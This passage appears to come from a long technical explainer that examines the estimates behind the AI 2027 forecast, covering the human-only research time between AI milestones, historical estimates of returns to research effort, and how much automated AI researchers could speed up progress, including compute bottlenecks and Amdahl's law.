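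The drop to 1.56 comes from an expectation of falling returns, but the forecasters seem to have counted the falling returns twice. They raised the number of jumps from 1.25 to 1.5, which makes ASI take more effort. They also cut the gain in the multiplier from the roughly 18-fold that 1.25 jumps would give to 8-fold. Falling returns justify only the first change, since ASI has to reach the same level of skill however much effort it takes. A better reason for the second is that half a jump of the original 1.25 goes toward mastering other subjects, which may do little for AI research. The remaining 0.75 of a jump would raise the multiplier about 5.6-fold.

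All these values are above 1, so progress speeds up once AI does all the research. At 2.77, each doubling of the multiplier takes 64% as long as the one before, and at 1.56 it takes 78% as long.

### FutureSearch's shorter estimate

Kokotajlo and Lifland also asked four professional forecasters for their views. FutureSearch's *Where the AI 2027 Report Gets It Wrong on Superintelligence Timelines* (2025) describes what the four contributed and where they disagreed with the scenario. Three of them estimated how long humans alone would take to get from SAR to SIAR, assuming that SAR arrives in 2027. Their combined estimate was 11.5 years, with a range of 1.75 to 27 years.

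Adding 11.5 years to a stock of 15 is 0.82 doublings of effort, compared with 1.17 in the *AI 2027* calculation. If the three accepted a starting stock of 10 years and the rule that the second gap takes twice as many doublings as the first, their estimate of 11.5 years would correspond to a first gap of about 3.6 years instead of 5.

The two forecasts differ much more at the upper end. The *AI 2027* formula gives more than 27 years whenever the first gap is longer than about 6.3 years, and in Kokotajlo and Lifland's distribution the chance of a first gap that long is over 40%. Part of the difference may come from the condition that SAR arrives in 2027. If SAR arrives that early, AI research is probably going well, and the next step may be easier too.

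FutureSearch's forecasters thought the step needed less research than the scenario's writers did, but they expected the developments in the scenario to come much later. Their reasons mainly concern how fast the research gets done. Experiments can take weeks or months to give results, and AI researchers would need a lot of background knowledge about the organisation they work in. AI companies might also put their resources into products instead of internal research. These factors would slow the research without increasing the amount needed to cross the gap.

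The two estimates aren't fully independent. According to the *AI 2027 Update* (2026), FutureSearch's forecasters studied Kokotajlo and Lifland's models of the period before the superhuman coder (SC), then adapted them. The update moved the forecasters' SC date from 2032 to 2031 but gave no new human-only times.

### How much of the calculation is judgment

Very little of this calculation is based on measurement. The factor of two follows from the definition of SIAR and the assumption of constant returns. The survey of eight researchers affects *r* and the progress multiplier but not the human-only times, which depend on three guesses: the years assigned to the first gap, the size of the stock and the number of jumps to ASI.

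In *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (Filan, 2026), a podcast interview about the forecast, Lifland called the human-only times rougher than the speed-up estimates. He thought the method's biggest weakness was that it is hard to know how to ask about the human-only times. Researchers asked how much a tenfold cut in computing power would slow their work may have some experience to draw on, but nobody has experience of improving a superhuman coder without being allowed to use it. Lifland said Kokotajlo had some ideas about the human-only times, which Lifland then extrapolated to further milestones.

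The two forecasters did not have time to estimate every input separately, so their agreement on the results doesn't independently confirm each number. In December 2025 they added a notice that the forecast relies substantially on intuitive judgment, and said there wasn't enough evidence to forecast without it.

The stock of 10 years can at least be compared with a growth rate. If the stock grew 25% a year, as Davidson expected cumulative research spending to do, the work done in 2025 would equal a quarter of all earlier work, so the stock at the start of 2025 would be about 4 years of work at 2025 staffing. By early 2027 it would be about 6.5 years. With a stock of 6.5 years instead of 10, a first gap of 5 years contains more doublings and leads to a second gap of about 24.5 years.

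The calculation also mixes units. Kokotajlo and Lifland count the stock in years of work at 2025 staffing, but their thought experiment holds the workforce at its size when the SC arrives, in 2027. If staff numbers doubled in between, a stock of 10 years at 2025 staffing would be only 5 years at 2027 staffing. Five more years would double it, and SAR to SIAR would take 30 years instead of 19.

*AI 2027 is a Bet Against Amdahl's Law* objected that the forecast is largely a series of guesses, each dependent on the ones before it. Errors can partly cancel when forecasters estimate the same quantity in several independent ways, but here an error in the first gap affects every later step, so the final result deserves much less confidence than any single step.

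The published intervals reflect much of this. The upper end is about 7 times the lower end for SC to SAR, 165 times for SAR to SIAR and more than 400,000 times for SIAR to ASI. But the intervals leave out uncertainty about the stock and the rule, because every run uses the same ones.

The critique also suggested that the times might be too short, because people tend to underestimate how long complex projects take. One of the forecasters agreed that this was a reasonable criticism to the extent that their method resembles planning a project. Another participant agreed that the bias could affect the human-only times, but said these were already long and thought they were somewhat too long overall.

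Part of the disagreement was about what an AI researcher has to do. The critique listed work beyond running experiments, such as cleaning data, designing tests of AI systems and managing large training runs. Its writer thought that if SAR has to do all of this, 1.5 to 10 years is too short for the step from SC. One of the forecasters replied that the milestone covers whatever researchers and engineers at AI companies currently do to make AI better at AI research, but was inclined to treat data collection separately. The estimate for the first gap therefore depends on how broadly a forecaster reads the definition and, through the formula, so do the estimates for every later step.

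With an estimate of *r* from past research, a forecaster would not need to guess the first gap, but would still need to guess the stock. Starting from a stock of 15 years, a tenfold gain in the value of AI research takes about 32 years of human work if *r* is 2, Davidson's best guess in 2022, and about 87 years if *r* is 1.2, the figure Davidson later adopted.

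## Estimating from past data what a doubling of effort buys

Researchers can estimate *r*, the returns to research effort, by choosing a kind of software and comparing how fast it has improved with how fast the effort behind it has grown. The comparison relies on Jones's 1995 growth equation. This method doesn't require researchers to imagine how long people would take to improve a superhuman coder.

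### The law of motion

If *A* is software quality and *R* is the research effort spent per year, the equation is

d*A*/d*t* = *a* × *A*^(1−*β*) × *R*^*λ*.

The left side is the amount by which software improves per year, and the constant *a* only sets the units. The exponent *λ* (lambda) captures the stepping-on-toes effect. If *λ* is 0.5, four times as many researchers make progress only twice as fast. The exponent *β* (beta) captures how quickly ideas get harder to find. If *β* is 0.5, the same staff improves software at half the percentage rate once the software is four times as good.

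To see how software depends on all past effort, multiply both sides by *A*^(*β*−1). The left side is then the rate of change of *A*^*β*/*β*, and adding up over time gives

*A*^*β* = *A*₀^*β* + *β* × *a* × (the sum of *R*^*λ* over time),

where *A*₀ is software quality when the count begins. Once the stock is large, *A*₀ hardly matters. If *λ* is 1, the sum is simply the research stock *S*, so doubling *S* doubles *A*^*β* and gives 1/*β* doublings of software. If *λ* is below 1 and effort grows at a steady percentage rate, the sum grows at only *λ* times that rate, and each effort doubling gives *λ*/*β* doublings of software. This ratio is *r*.

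The ratio applies to a growing workforce. Because the equation adds up *R*^*λ* rather than *R*, a given number of person-years achieves more when fewer people work for longer. *AI 2027* gives its human-only times for a fixed workforce without adjusting for this, which amounts to setting *λ* to 1.

The evidence that *r* stays constant is mostly indirect. Forethought points to transistors and solar panels, whose costs fell by a steady percentage with each doubling of cumulative production for decades. These are doublings of production rather than research effort, though research spending on both technologies also grew exponentially. The equation also puts no limit on how much work can happen at once, so it implies that an infinite staff would make infinite progress within minutes. In *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, Ho and Whitfill note that Jones designed it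 for economies whose inputs and outputs grow by a few percent a year, whereas automated AI research might multiply its inputs many times within a few years.

### A check on the size of the stock

The integral also links the size of the stock to two quantities that researchers try to measure. If *λ* is 1 and *A*₀ is negligible, the growth rate of software is *g* = *R*/(*βS*). Rearranging gives

*S*/*R* = 1/(*β* × *g*) = *r*/*g*.

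*S*/*R* is the stock measured in years of work at the current level of effort. The growth rate *g* is continuous, so it is 0.69 a year for software that doubles every year and 1.10 for software that triples. Choosing any two of the stock, the growth rate and the returns fixes the third.

| Yearly improvement in software | Stock if *r* = 1.2 | Stock if *r* = 2.8 | Stock if *r* = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
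| 1.5 times | 3.0 years | 6.9 years | 9.9 years |
| 3 times | 1.1 years | 2.5 years | 3.6 years |
| 10 times | 0.5 years | 1.2 years | 1.7 years |

Most of these stocks are small because most of the work in a fast-growing field is recent. OpenAI's staff grew about 2.3-fold a year after late 2022. If research effort had always grown at that rate, all the research so far would equal 1.2 years of work by the current staff. A *λ* below 1 makes the stocks larger, and a *λ* of 0.5 doubles every entry in the table.

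*AI 2027* assumes a stock of 10 years and implies an *r* of about 2.8 to 4. Those numbers are consistent only if software improves by a factor of about 1.3 to 1.5 a year. Estimates of training efficiency, meaning how much less compute a developer needs to train a system to a given standard, are usually closer to a factor of 3 a year.

The mixed units noted earlier cause part of the mismatch. If staff grew 2.3-fold a year, the research effort accumulated by the start of 2027 would equal about 6 years of work at 2025 staffing, but only 1.2 years at 2027 staffing.

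The *r* in *AI 2027* also refers to the value of research labour, which may grow more slowly than training efficiency. Under the lower of the two conversions described earlier, ten times the effective compute makes AI researchers 2.2 times as skilled. If training efficiency triples every year, software progress alone raises their skill by about 46% a year.

Suppose that rate is right, and that 5 years of human work separate the automated median researcher from the superhuman AI researcher (SAR), whose research taste is 3.25 times as good. The only stock that satisfies both conditions is about 3.6 years, which makes *r* about 1.35. The step from SAR to the superintelligent AI researcher (SIAR) then takes about 40 years of human work instead of 19.

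Under the higher conversion, in which ten times the effective compute makes researchers four times as skilled, the stock falls to 1 year, *r* falls to 0.66 and the step takes about 210 years. This looks strange, since faster progress should bring SIAR closer. It happens because the 5-year guess is hard to reconcile with software that improves so quickly. If a forecaster instead sets *r* at 1.2 and calculates the first gap from the equation, the higher conversion gives about 3 years for the first step and 30 for the second.

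### How researchers count past effort

Since *r* is the growth of software divided by the growth of effort, estimating it requires a measure of effort, and no one has a complete record of who contributed to AI software. *Estimating Idea Production* (Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho, 2024) describes how much the estimate depends on whose work is counted. Progress in chess engines could reflect the work of a few people on the leading engines or of everyone in the world who works on game-playing programs. In a new field, the narrow count usually grows much faster because it starts from a lower base, so it gives a lower *r*.

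Counts of authors or papers have this boundary problem. Modern language models use "residual connections", a design feature inspired by work on computer vision, so a count of papers on language misses some of the work that improved language models. Adding all vision papers would include much work that had nothing to do with language. Counting papers instead of authors gives more weight to productive researchers, but it leaves out people who train models and publish nothing.

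Spending covers every kind of input, but when it rises, some of the extra money goes into higher pay instead of more research. Economists try to correct for this by dividing spending by researchers' wages. Company records of staff and compute are closer to frontier AI development. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, assembled such records for OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. These records omit academic research, which has probably grown more slowly than the companies. Including it would lower the estimated growth of effort and raise the estimate of *r*. The correction might be small, though, if academic ideas often fail at the scale of frontier models.

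### Estimates for chess, vision and language

Erdil and colleagues had their best data for Stockfish, an open-source chess engine. Its developers measure how much each change improves the engine's play, and the researchers converted those gains into the extra computing time that would have improved play equally. They measured effort by the number of tests that developers ran on proposed changes, and estimated an *r* of 0.83, with a standard error of 0.15.

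For computer vision, reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) and two kinds of mathematical problem-solving software, the researchers had only an average rate of improvement over several years. They combined each rate with the number of people publishing in that field, using Bayesian inference, which starts from a broad range of possible values and narrows it as data come in. Each field had only one data point. All four central estimates were above 1, but none was clearly distinguishable from 1. Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?*, a summary of the study, gives most weight to the chess result because the chess data are the best.

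Ho and Whitfill repeated the exercise in 2025 for vision and reinforcement learning and added language models, this time counting papers.

| Software | Measure of effort | Central estimate of *r* | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stockfish chess engine | Tests of proposed changes | 0.83 | 0.53 to 1.12 |
| Linear programming | Authors | 1.1 | |
| Computer vision | Authors | 1.4 | 0.8 to 2.4 |
| Reinforcement learning | Authors | 1.6 | |
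| Boolean satisfiability solvers | Authors | 3.5 | |
| Computer vision | Papers | 1.26 | 0.73 to 2.09 |
| Language models | Papers | 1.89 | 1.07 to 3.21 |

The range for chess covers 95% of the probability, and the others cover 90%. Ho and Whitfill's interval for reinforcement learning runs from 0.38 to 2.71. In September 2026, Chan and colleagues cited the three newer estimates as a range from 1.2 to 1.9 and treated them as the main historical evidence that diminishing returns would not stop an acceleration. They described the count as the number of authors, although Ho and Whitfill describe it in their appendix as the number of papers.

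Language models are the only field in the table whose whole range is above 1, and the field most relevant to future AI researchers. But their estimate relies on a single growth rate, and other results suggest that the method cannot recover much detail from so little data. *λ* averages 1.40 across Ho and Whitfill's three fields, which would mean that twice as many researchers make progress more than twice as fast, the opposite of the stepping-on-toes effect. Erdil and colleagues also report that often no measure of effort explains past progress significantly better than assuming that effort makes no difference.

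Ho and Whitfill tried a second method for language models, based on OpenAI from 2022 to 2025. Staff grew at a continuous rate of 0.85 a year and spending on compute at 1.3. Compute makes up about two-thirds of research spending, so they gave it two-thirds of the weight, which means total effort grew at about 1.15 a year. Software efficiency grew at about 1.1, which puts *r* at about 0.96. This estimate counts compute as part of effort, and *r* would be lower if only labour could grow.

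This method assumes steady growth. When a company suddenly starts hiring faster, the flow of new work jumps, but the research stock and the software take time to catch up. The ratio of current growth rates then understates *r*. OpenAI's rapid expansion after the release of ChatGPT may have had this effect.

The growth rate of software is even less certain. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* collects estimates of yearly gains in training efficiency that range from 1.1-fold to 300-fold. Its best guess, which includes training after the initial "pretraining" phase, is tenfold, with an 80% interval from 2 to 50. Ho and Whitfill's growth rate of 1.1 corresponds to a threefold yearly gain, and using a tenfold gain instead would roughly double *r*, from 0.96 to 2.0. On the other hand, one widely used method treats every company's software as equally good at a given date, and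 correcting this could make the estimated growth rate as much as nine times slower.

### From the historical record to a forecast

The historical estimates come from a period when compute was growing, and they mostly measure savings in training. Forethought adjusted for both in its March 2025 report, guessing that *r* was about 1 to 4 in recent conditions and about 0.5 to 2 if hardware stopped growing. Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025), published that August, breaks the adjustment into steps, starting from Epoch AI's computer vision estimate and ending at 1.2, the figure Davidson later adopted.

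| Adjustment | *r* afterwards |
|---|---|
| Start from training efficiency in computer vision | 1.4 |
| Count new abilities as well as savings (× 2) | 2.8 |
| Add improvements made after pretraining, such as fine-tuning and tools (× 1.45) | 4 |
| Stop the growth of compute for experiments | 3 |
| Remove easy gains that come from working at new hardware scales (× 9/16) | 1.7 |
| Let returns fall as software approaches its limits (− 0.5) | 1.2 |

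The result is close to the starting point because the upward and downward adjustments nearly cancel. The first two together multiply *r* by 2.9, and the last three divide it by 3.3. Forethought gives a median of 1.2 and a range from 0.4 to 3.6, distributed uniformly on a log scale, which puts the chance that *r* is above 1 at about 60%. A modest change in any adjustment could move the median below 1.

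The factor of 9/16 is the ratio of two measured doubling times for training efficiency in image recognition. Epoch AI found a doubling time of 9 months, while OpenAI, which held performance fixed, found 16 months. Forethought attributes the difference to easy gains that appear whenever researchers can work at a new scale of hardware. But the studies also used different methods and covered different periods, so some of the difference may be unrelated to hardware.

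For its last adjustment, Forethought assumes that software can improve by about ten more orders of magnitude before reaching its limits, that *r* falls linearly to zero over that range, and that three of those orders of magnitude will be used up by 2030. It acknowledges that returns could instead worsen much earlier, or hold steady until software is close to its limits.

### Cheaper AI or more capable AI

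The largest upward adjustment, the factor of 2 for new abilities, is also the most disputed. A company that doubles its training efficiency can train the same system with half the compute, but companies usually prefer to spend the same compute on a better system. To put both kinds of gain on one scale, Forethought counts an improvement as a doubling of software if it speeds up AI research as much as running twice as many copies would. It estimates that doubling effective training compute is worth about 1.7 such doublings based on small machine learning experiments, and about 2.5 based on studies of human productivity. It settled on 2, giving more weight to the experiments.

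Kokotajlo and Lifland argue for a larger factor because older methods might never reach some abilities. This argument is strongest for SIAR, which differs from SAR only in skill. But Ho and Whitfill point out that measuring intelligence directly could lower *r*, since intelligence has plausibly grown much more slowly than effective compute. The two arguments are compatible because a small gain in intelligence could be worth a great many extra copies, though past data on compute savings do not show how many.

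A forecaster can avoid the conversion by counting only savings, but the historical estimates mostly concern the cost of training a model. The number of AI researchers a company can run depends instead on the cost of running a model (inference). When a company makes training four times as efficient, standard scaling rules suggest that running a model of a given ability becomes only two to four times as efficient. Forethought therefore cuts the starting figure from 1.4 to about 1 in its alternative estimate, which ignores new abilities. It then raises the figure to between 1 and 2 to account for techniques that make trained models cheaper to run, such as storing their numbers less precisely or sending easy tasks to smaller models.

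The efficiency of training AI systems and the efficiency of running them have at least sometimes improved together. OpenAI found that the compute needed to run an image-recognition system of fixed quality fell 18-fold between 2012 and 2017, halving about every 15 months, compared with 16 months for training. Chan and colleagues consider it unknown whether research effort yields similar returns for both.

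### Software gains that depended on growing compute

Some software improvements help much more at large scale. Gundlach and colleagues compared the transformer, the design behind modern language models, with an older design called the LSTM. Epoch AI reports that the transformer was 6.3 times as efficient in a training run of 10¹⁵ operations and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10¹⁶. Extending the trend to 10²³ operations implies a gain of more than 20,000-fold. Almost all of that gain comes from the switch to the transformer and a better balance between model size and training data.

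A company that adopted the transformer and then kept buying chips would have recorded rising software efficiency every year without discovering anything new. Estimates of *r* would count those gains as the work of researchers employed at the time, even though the gains would stop if compute stopped growing. According to Tadepalli's account of the same experiment, the changes it covered made training 6,930 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023, but only a factor of about 2.6 did not depend on scale. That factor is equivalent to a growth rate of 0.09 a year. Dividing that rate by the recent growth rate of laboratory staff gives an *r* of about 0.1.

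This figure is probably too low for AI software as a whole. The experiment used at most 10¹⁸ operations, so its results for frontier scale are extrapolated across five orders of magnitude. It also left out better training data and most of what companies do after pretraining. Epoch AI's newsletter notes that models kept improving over the preceding year without much growth in training compute. Designs whose benefits depend on scale cannot easily explain that improvement, and the newsletter's author thinks better data are the likelier reason.

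Better data create a separate problem for estimating *r*, because counts of researchers or papers leave out the billions of dollars AI companies spend on data and on practice environments for their models. If this spending has grown faster than the research staff, total effort has grown faster than these counts, and *r* is lower than estimated.

### Separating efficiency from capability

Tadepalli's *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, published in October 2026, replaces the single *r* with two. In this model, AI research consists of many tasks, all of which must be done. "Capability" is the share of them that AI can do at all, and "efficiency" is how much work a unit of compute does on those tasks. With fixed compute and a fixed human staff, AI research keeps accelerating only if both improve fast enough. Efficiency gains alone leave research limited by the tasks that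 still need people, while capability gains alone spread a fixed amount of AI labour over more and more tasks.

The efficiency returns are close to the *r* of earlier studies, but they are based mainly on inference efficiency. Tadepalli's primary source estimates that, after allowing for better hardware, the cost of reaching a fixed score on graduate-level science questions fell 3.2-fold a year among open models. Pooling this with three estimates of training efficiency, including the 0.09 above, gives an efficiency growth rate of 0.92 a year. The number of staff at the leading laboratories grew at 0.86 a year, so the efficiency returns are 0.92/0.86, or 1.07, with a 95% interval from 0.45 to 2.52.

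For the capability returns, Tadepalli uses "time horizons" measured by the evaluation nonprofit METR. A model's time horizon is the length of task, in the time a skilled person would need, that the model completes half the time. Since 2023, it has doubled every 131 days at the frontier. The calculation goes as follows:

1. At recent hiring rates, research effort doubles in about 10 months, during which the time horizon doubles a little more than twice.
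2. Software accounts for 46% of that growth and compute for the rest, so software alone doubles the horizon about once.
3. Judging by the lengths of METR's test tasks, each doubling of the horizon automates about 60% of the work that still needs people. The human share therefore shrinks by a factor of about 2.5.
4. With fewer tasks left to hold them up, the same staff could oversee about 11 times as much research if AI labour were unlimited.

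An 11-fold increase is 3.45 doublings, so the capability returns are 3.45, with a 95% interval from 0.60 to 8.22. Step 4 raises the ceiling on research output, but actual output approaches that ceiling only as AI labour becomes more plentiful, which depends on efficiency.

When Tadepalli varied all the inputs within their plausible ranges, both returns exceeded 1 in 49% of the simulations. The return on efficiency was the lower of the two in 80% of them. The result depends mainly on how fast efficiency is improving. None of the simulations in the fifth with the slowest improvement produced a lasting acceleration, compared with 85% in the fifth with the fastest. Tadepalli does not treat the 49% as a probability, because the data are noisy and come from different periods. For example, the inference prices cover April 2024 to November 2025, while the main estimate for pretraining covers 2012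 to 2023.

The capability estimate depends on the assumptions that METR's tasks have the same mix of lengths as real AI research and that a task's length determines how hard it is to automate. Choosing a good experiment may take a skilled researcher only an hour, so a model could have a long time horizon and still choose experiments badly. The model also treats better work on a task that AI can already do as equivalent to doing the task more efficiently, so it leaves out any acceleration from superhuman research taste.

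## Estimating how much AI speeds up the research

Work that would take humans alone 19 years takes about nine months at 25 times the normal pace, but almost four years at 5 times. So forecasters need the progress multiplier as much as the size of the gap, and they have to estimate it for AI systems that nobody has built.

### What the multiplier counts

Kokotajlo and Lifland define the multiplier as the number of weeks of progress without AI help that equal one week with it. They compare two versions of the same AI company. In one, AI systems built after 2024 help choose, design and run experiments. In the other, people do all that work, though they may still use AI as research material, for example to generate training data or as the subject of an experiment. Neither version may increase its computing power, or the size of its largest training run, by more than about 1%.

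The multiplier's baseline is a company without AI help that has the staff and chips it would have had if past growth had continued, not whatever human staff remain.

Many published figures measure the gain to one worker instead. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites self-reported gains of 1.4 to about 4 times. A company's research speeds up by less, because faster workers still share the same chips. Cunningham and colleagues apply the economic rule that, if a company minimizes its costs, research effort responds to each input in proportion to that input's share of spending. They cite an estimate that researchers' pay makes up about a third of the cost of training a model. If that share stayed constant, doubling each researcher's output would multiply research effort by 2^(1/3), or about 1.26.

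The multiplier also differs from the speed-up of AI progress as a whole, which depends partly on the growth of compute. Forethought assumes that software and compute have each contributed half of recent progress. If software improves ten times as fast while compute grows at its usual rate, AI as a whole improves 5.5 times as fast.

### The superhuman coder

Kokotajlo and Lifland start with a typical month at an AI company. One large training run takes most of the compute, and research teams share the rest, testing ideas in tiny runs before trying the best ones at larger scale. A superhuman coder (SC) would make coding about 100 times faster, but most of the benefit would come from organising the work differently once code took almost no effort to write.

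| Change | Effect on the pace of research |
|---|---|
| Concentrating compute on the most urgent project | 1.5 to 3 times |
| Running smaller experiments | 1.2 to 2 times |
| Wasting less compute on bugs and failed runs | 1.2 to 2 times |
| Learning more from each experiment | 1.1 to 1.5 times |
| Blind spots that all copies of the AI share | 0.8 to 1 times |

The largest gain comes from changing how companies divide up their chips. Suppose the most important team normally gets 20% of them. If it got all of them today, it might work only 1.5 times faster, because the chips would be mostly idle while the team wrote its next program. If programming took almost no time, each experiment could start soon after the last one ended, and the team could work about five times faster.

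Together, the five ranges give a multiplier of 5.8, with a 90% interval of 3.4 to 10. Kokotajlo and Lifland settled on 5. They thought the true figure might be higher, because an SC would also help somewhat with choosing experiments. But the same method gave an implausibly high answer for the next milestone, which suggested that the true figure was lower.

### Three estimates for the superhuman AI researcher

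For the superhuman AI researcher (SAR), Kokotajlo and Lifland first extended the list with better experiment design, further savings from small experiments, and better research taste, which comes from having more researchers think about each decision and from having better researchers. They also increased the penalty for shared blind spots. The midpoints of the new ranges multiply to about 74. Including the SC's own speed-up, the total was 417, with a 90% interval of 130 to 1,900.

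They set this figure aside because it felt too high. Some evidence suggests that the method overstates the total. Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* (2025) asked five researchers about a similar scenario. Their direct estimates of the overall speed-up averaged about 5, but their estimates for separate improvements multiplied to about 14. The improvements probably overlap. For example, if a check for bugs prevents a useless experiment, the ability to stop experiments early saves nothing more in that case.

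The SC's multiplier of 5 comes from the same kind of list. Dividing the original 5.8 by 2.8, the ratio between the researchers' two answers, would give about 2. That correction may be too large for a shorter list, but Kokotajlo and Lifland made a much smaller one, from 5.8 to 5.

Their preferred method for SAR starts with the company's present staff and changes one thing at a time.

| Change | Factor | Running total |
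|---|---|---|
| Everyone works 30 times faster with the same chips | 7 | 7 |
| There are 30 times as many of them | 3 (1.5 to 6) | 21 |
| Everyone is as good as the best researcher | 2.5 (1.25 to 5) | 52 |
| Copies of one AI share blind spots | 0.25 to 0.95 | 26 |

People who work 30 times faster have only a thirtieth as much compute for each hour of their own working time. To estimate how much that would slow them down, Kokotajlo and Lifland used two informal polls. The median answer among 185 people on Twitter was that ten times the compute would make their research 1.2 to 2 times as fast, probably near the top of that range. The median answer among six AI safety researchers was 1.18 times. These researchers also said that with a tenth of their compute they would work at 60% of their current speed, with answers ranging from 20% of current speed to no slowdown.

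Kokotajlo and Lifland lowered the poll's median of 60% to 40% because researchers at leading companies rely more on compute. Assuming that every tenfold cut in compute has the same proportional effect, they calculated that a thirtyfold cut would leave people working at 22% of full speed. Thirty times 22% is 6.6, which they rounded to 7. Their formula, 0.4 raised to the power log 30/log 10, gives 26%, so the first factor should be nearly 8. This error matters much less than the choice of 40%, because the poll's median would give a factor of 14 and its lowest answer would give less than 3.

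Because the AIs would also work around the clock, Lifland would have raised the factor to about 10. Kokotajlo kept it at 7, partly because the polls were about a tenfold cut and provide little evidence about much larger ones.

The later factors rest on less evidence. The factor of 3 comes from considering what extra researchers could do while chips were scarce, such as watching experiments as they ran or working on theory. The factor of 2.5 is the square root of the 6.25 from the survey of median and best researchers, a reduction made because a real company's staff already includes some of its best people. The penalty for lost diversity halves the estimate, and Kokotajlo and Lifland call it a wild guess.

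The third estimate uses the five interviews directly. In March 2024, Forethought's interviewers asked current and former staff of leading AI companies to imagine 30 digital copies of every employee, each as skilled as the original but thinking 30 times faster. In this scenario, compute for research would keep growing at its usual rate, and extra chips would run the copies. The researchers' expectations ranged from three years of AI progress in two years to 60 years of progress in three.

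Kokotajlo and Lifland took the average answer of about 5 and doubled it, because the question covered AI progress as a whole and they wanted the speed-up for software. They then multiplied by 2.5 to account for every copy being as good as the best researcher. This gave 24, with a 90% interval of 5 to 112, which was close to the 26 from the other method, so they adopted 25.

The agreement is weaker than it looks. Both calculations use the same factor of 2.5, and only one includes the penalty for lost diversity. The interviewees imagined copies of the whole staff, which would preserve the differences between people. Replacing them all with copies of a few excellent AIs would lose those differences, so the penalty should apply here too, which would reduce 24 to about 12.

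The interview answers also depended on how much progress the question covered. One researcher expected three years of progress to come 10 times faster, but ten years of progress only about 3 times faster. That could reflect ideas getting harder to find, which Kokotajlo and Lifland already count in the number of effort doublings. Another researcher's estimate rose from 1.5 times faster for three years of progress to 3 times faster for thirty. The interviewers found all five people through their professional networks and consider them most representative of researchers who expect rapid progress.

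### Beyond the best human researcher

The superintelligent AI researcher (SIAR) differs from SAR only in skill, so Kokotajlo and Lifland multiply SAR's 25-fold speedup by 10 to get 250. The 10 is the rounded square of the 3.25-fold gap in research taste. They multiply by a further 8 to get 2,000 for artificial superintelligence (ASI). Both steps assume that an AI ten times better at choosing and interpreting experiments makes progress ten times faster with the same chips.

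They expect the multiplier to level off eventually but do not know where. *AI 2027* has it reach 1,000,000 by 2035, though Kokotajlo and Lifland say the story would be much the same if it stopped at 1,000. The definition becomes hard to use at these levels, because if an AI discovers something that people would never have found alone, no number of weeks of human-only research equals the week in which the AI found it.

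### Forethought's lower range

Forethought's August 2025 model uses the scenario from the interviews, in which AI replaces each researcher with 30 equally skilled copies working 30 times faster. That workforce has SAR's numbers and speed without its exceptional skill. Forethought collected several estimates of how much faster software would then improve:

- The interviewees' direct answers imply 10 times, after doubling to convert from AI progress as a whole.
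- Their answers about separate improvements imply 28 times.
- The polls about reduced compute imply 21 times, which matches the first two steps of Kokotajlo and Lifland's chain.
- A simple economic model gives 15 times.

In the economic model, labour and compute are equally important, and the pace of research rises with the square root of each. Making everyone 30 times faster therefore speeds up research by √30, or 5.5 times. Having 30 times as many researchers helps less because they duplicate one another's work, so Forethought raises 30 to the power 0.3 instead of 0.5, which gives 2.8. Multiplying the two effects gives a total speed-up of 15 times.

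Forethought nevertheless chose a median of 8, lower than all four estimates, with a range of 2 to 32. It reasoned that less capable AI systems would already have sped up research and used up some of the easy improvements. Kokotajlo and Lifland count that effect in their effort doublings instead. Forethought also compares the new pace with that of 2020 to 2024, so its 8 cannot simply replace the 25 in Kokotajlo and Lifland's calculation.

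### Tasks that AI cannot speed up

Amdahl's law, a rule from computer engineering, limits how much a process can gain when only part of it gets faster. If a fraction *f* of the work stays at its old speed and the rest goes *s* times faster, the whole process speeds up by

1 / (*f* + (1 − *f*)/*s*).

If 10% of AI research cannot be automated, the speed-up can never exceed 10, however fast AI does the other 90%.

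The law applies most directly to the SC, which mainly speeds up coding. In Epoch AI's *Interviewing AI researchers on automation of AI R&D*, researchers said planning was vital but took less time than coding and debugging. If coding takes 80% of the time on a project and becomes 100 times faster, the project goes 4.8 times faster. If coding takes half the time, the same coding speedup makes the project only about twice as fast.

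Kokotajlo and Lifland reply that Amdahl's law assumes researchers keep doing the same tasks. If implementing experiments takes half of researchers' time and AI cannot speed it up, the law limits the overall speedup to a factor of two. But if AI chooses experiments that are three times as informative, research can go three times as fast even though each experiment takes just as long.

This reply works only if there are much better experiments to choose. Forethought's interviewees disagreed about whether there are. One thought many people were already very good at selecting experiments and that noisy results limited further improvement. Another thought a few experiments were worth far more than the rest, so an AI workforce might find more of the valuable ones. The reply also applies more strongly to SAR and SIAR than to the SC, whose definition doesn't require exceptional taste.

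The share of work that needs people may also shrink. If it falls from 10% to 5%, the maximum speed-up rises from 10 times to 20 times. Tadepalli's capability returns account for this. Chan and colleagues cite theoretical work suggesting that fast enough automation could overcome such bottlenecks, but say there is no good evidence on which tasks will remain hard to automate.

Cunningham and colleagues describe a similar limit within AI software. Suppose training relies on two processes that use equal amounts of compute, and AI can improve only one. Even if AI reduces that process's compute to almost nothing, training becomes only twice as efficient. Progress might surge while AI improves that process and then stall. They expect AI to help most where results take few resources to check, as when making a model cheaper to run, and less with new model designs, which take more resources to test.

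### Experiments and the supply of compute

Most of Forethought's interviewees thought the time needed to run experiments would be the main limit on an automated company. Whether extra researchers can make up for a lack of chips depends on the elasticity of substitution between labour and compute, σ. If compute becomes 1% cheaper relative to labour, a company that minimises its costs will raise its ratio of compute to labour by σ%. A high σ means each can easily replace the other.

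Whitfill and Wu combine labour *L* and research compute *K* into a single research input:

*F* = [*γK*^((*σ*−1)/*σ*) + (1 − *γ*)*L*^((*σ*−1)/*σ*)]^(*σ*/(*σ*−1)).

The weight *γ* (gamma) sets how much compute matters. If σ is below 1, the exponent on labour is negative, so the labour term shrinks towards zero as *L* grows, and total research input approaches a ceiling that depends only on compute. If σ is 1, the formula becomes *K*^*γ* × *L*^(1−*γ*), which has no ceiling.

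The table gives the gain in research input from extra labour when labour and compute start equal and have equal weight.

| σ | 10 times the labour | 900 times the labour | Unlimited labour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.8 times | 2.0 times | 2 times |
| 0.8 | 2.7 times | 8.2 times | 16 times |
| 1 | 3.2 times | 30 times | No limit |
| 2 | 4.3 times | 240 times | No limit |

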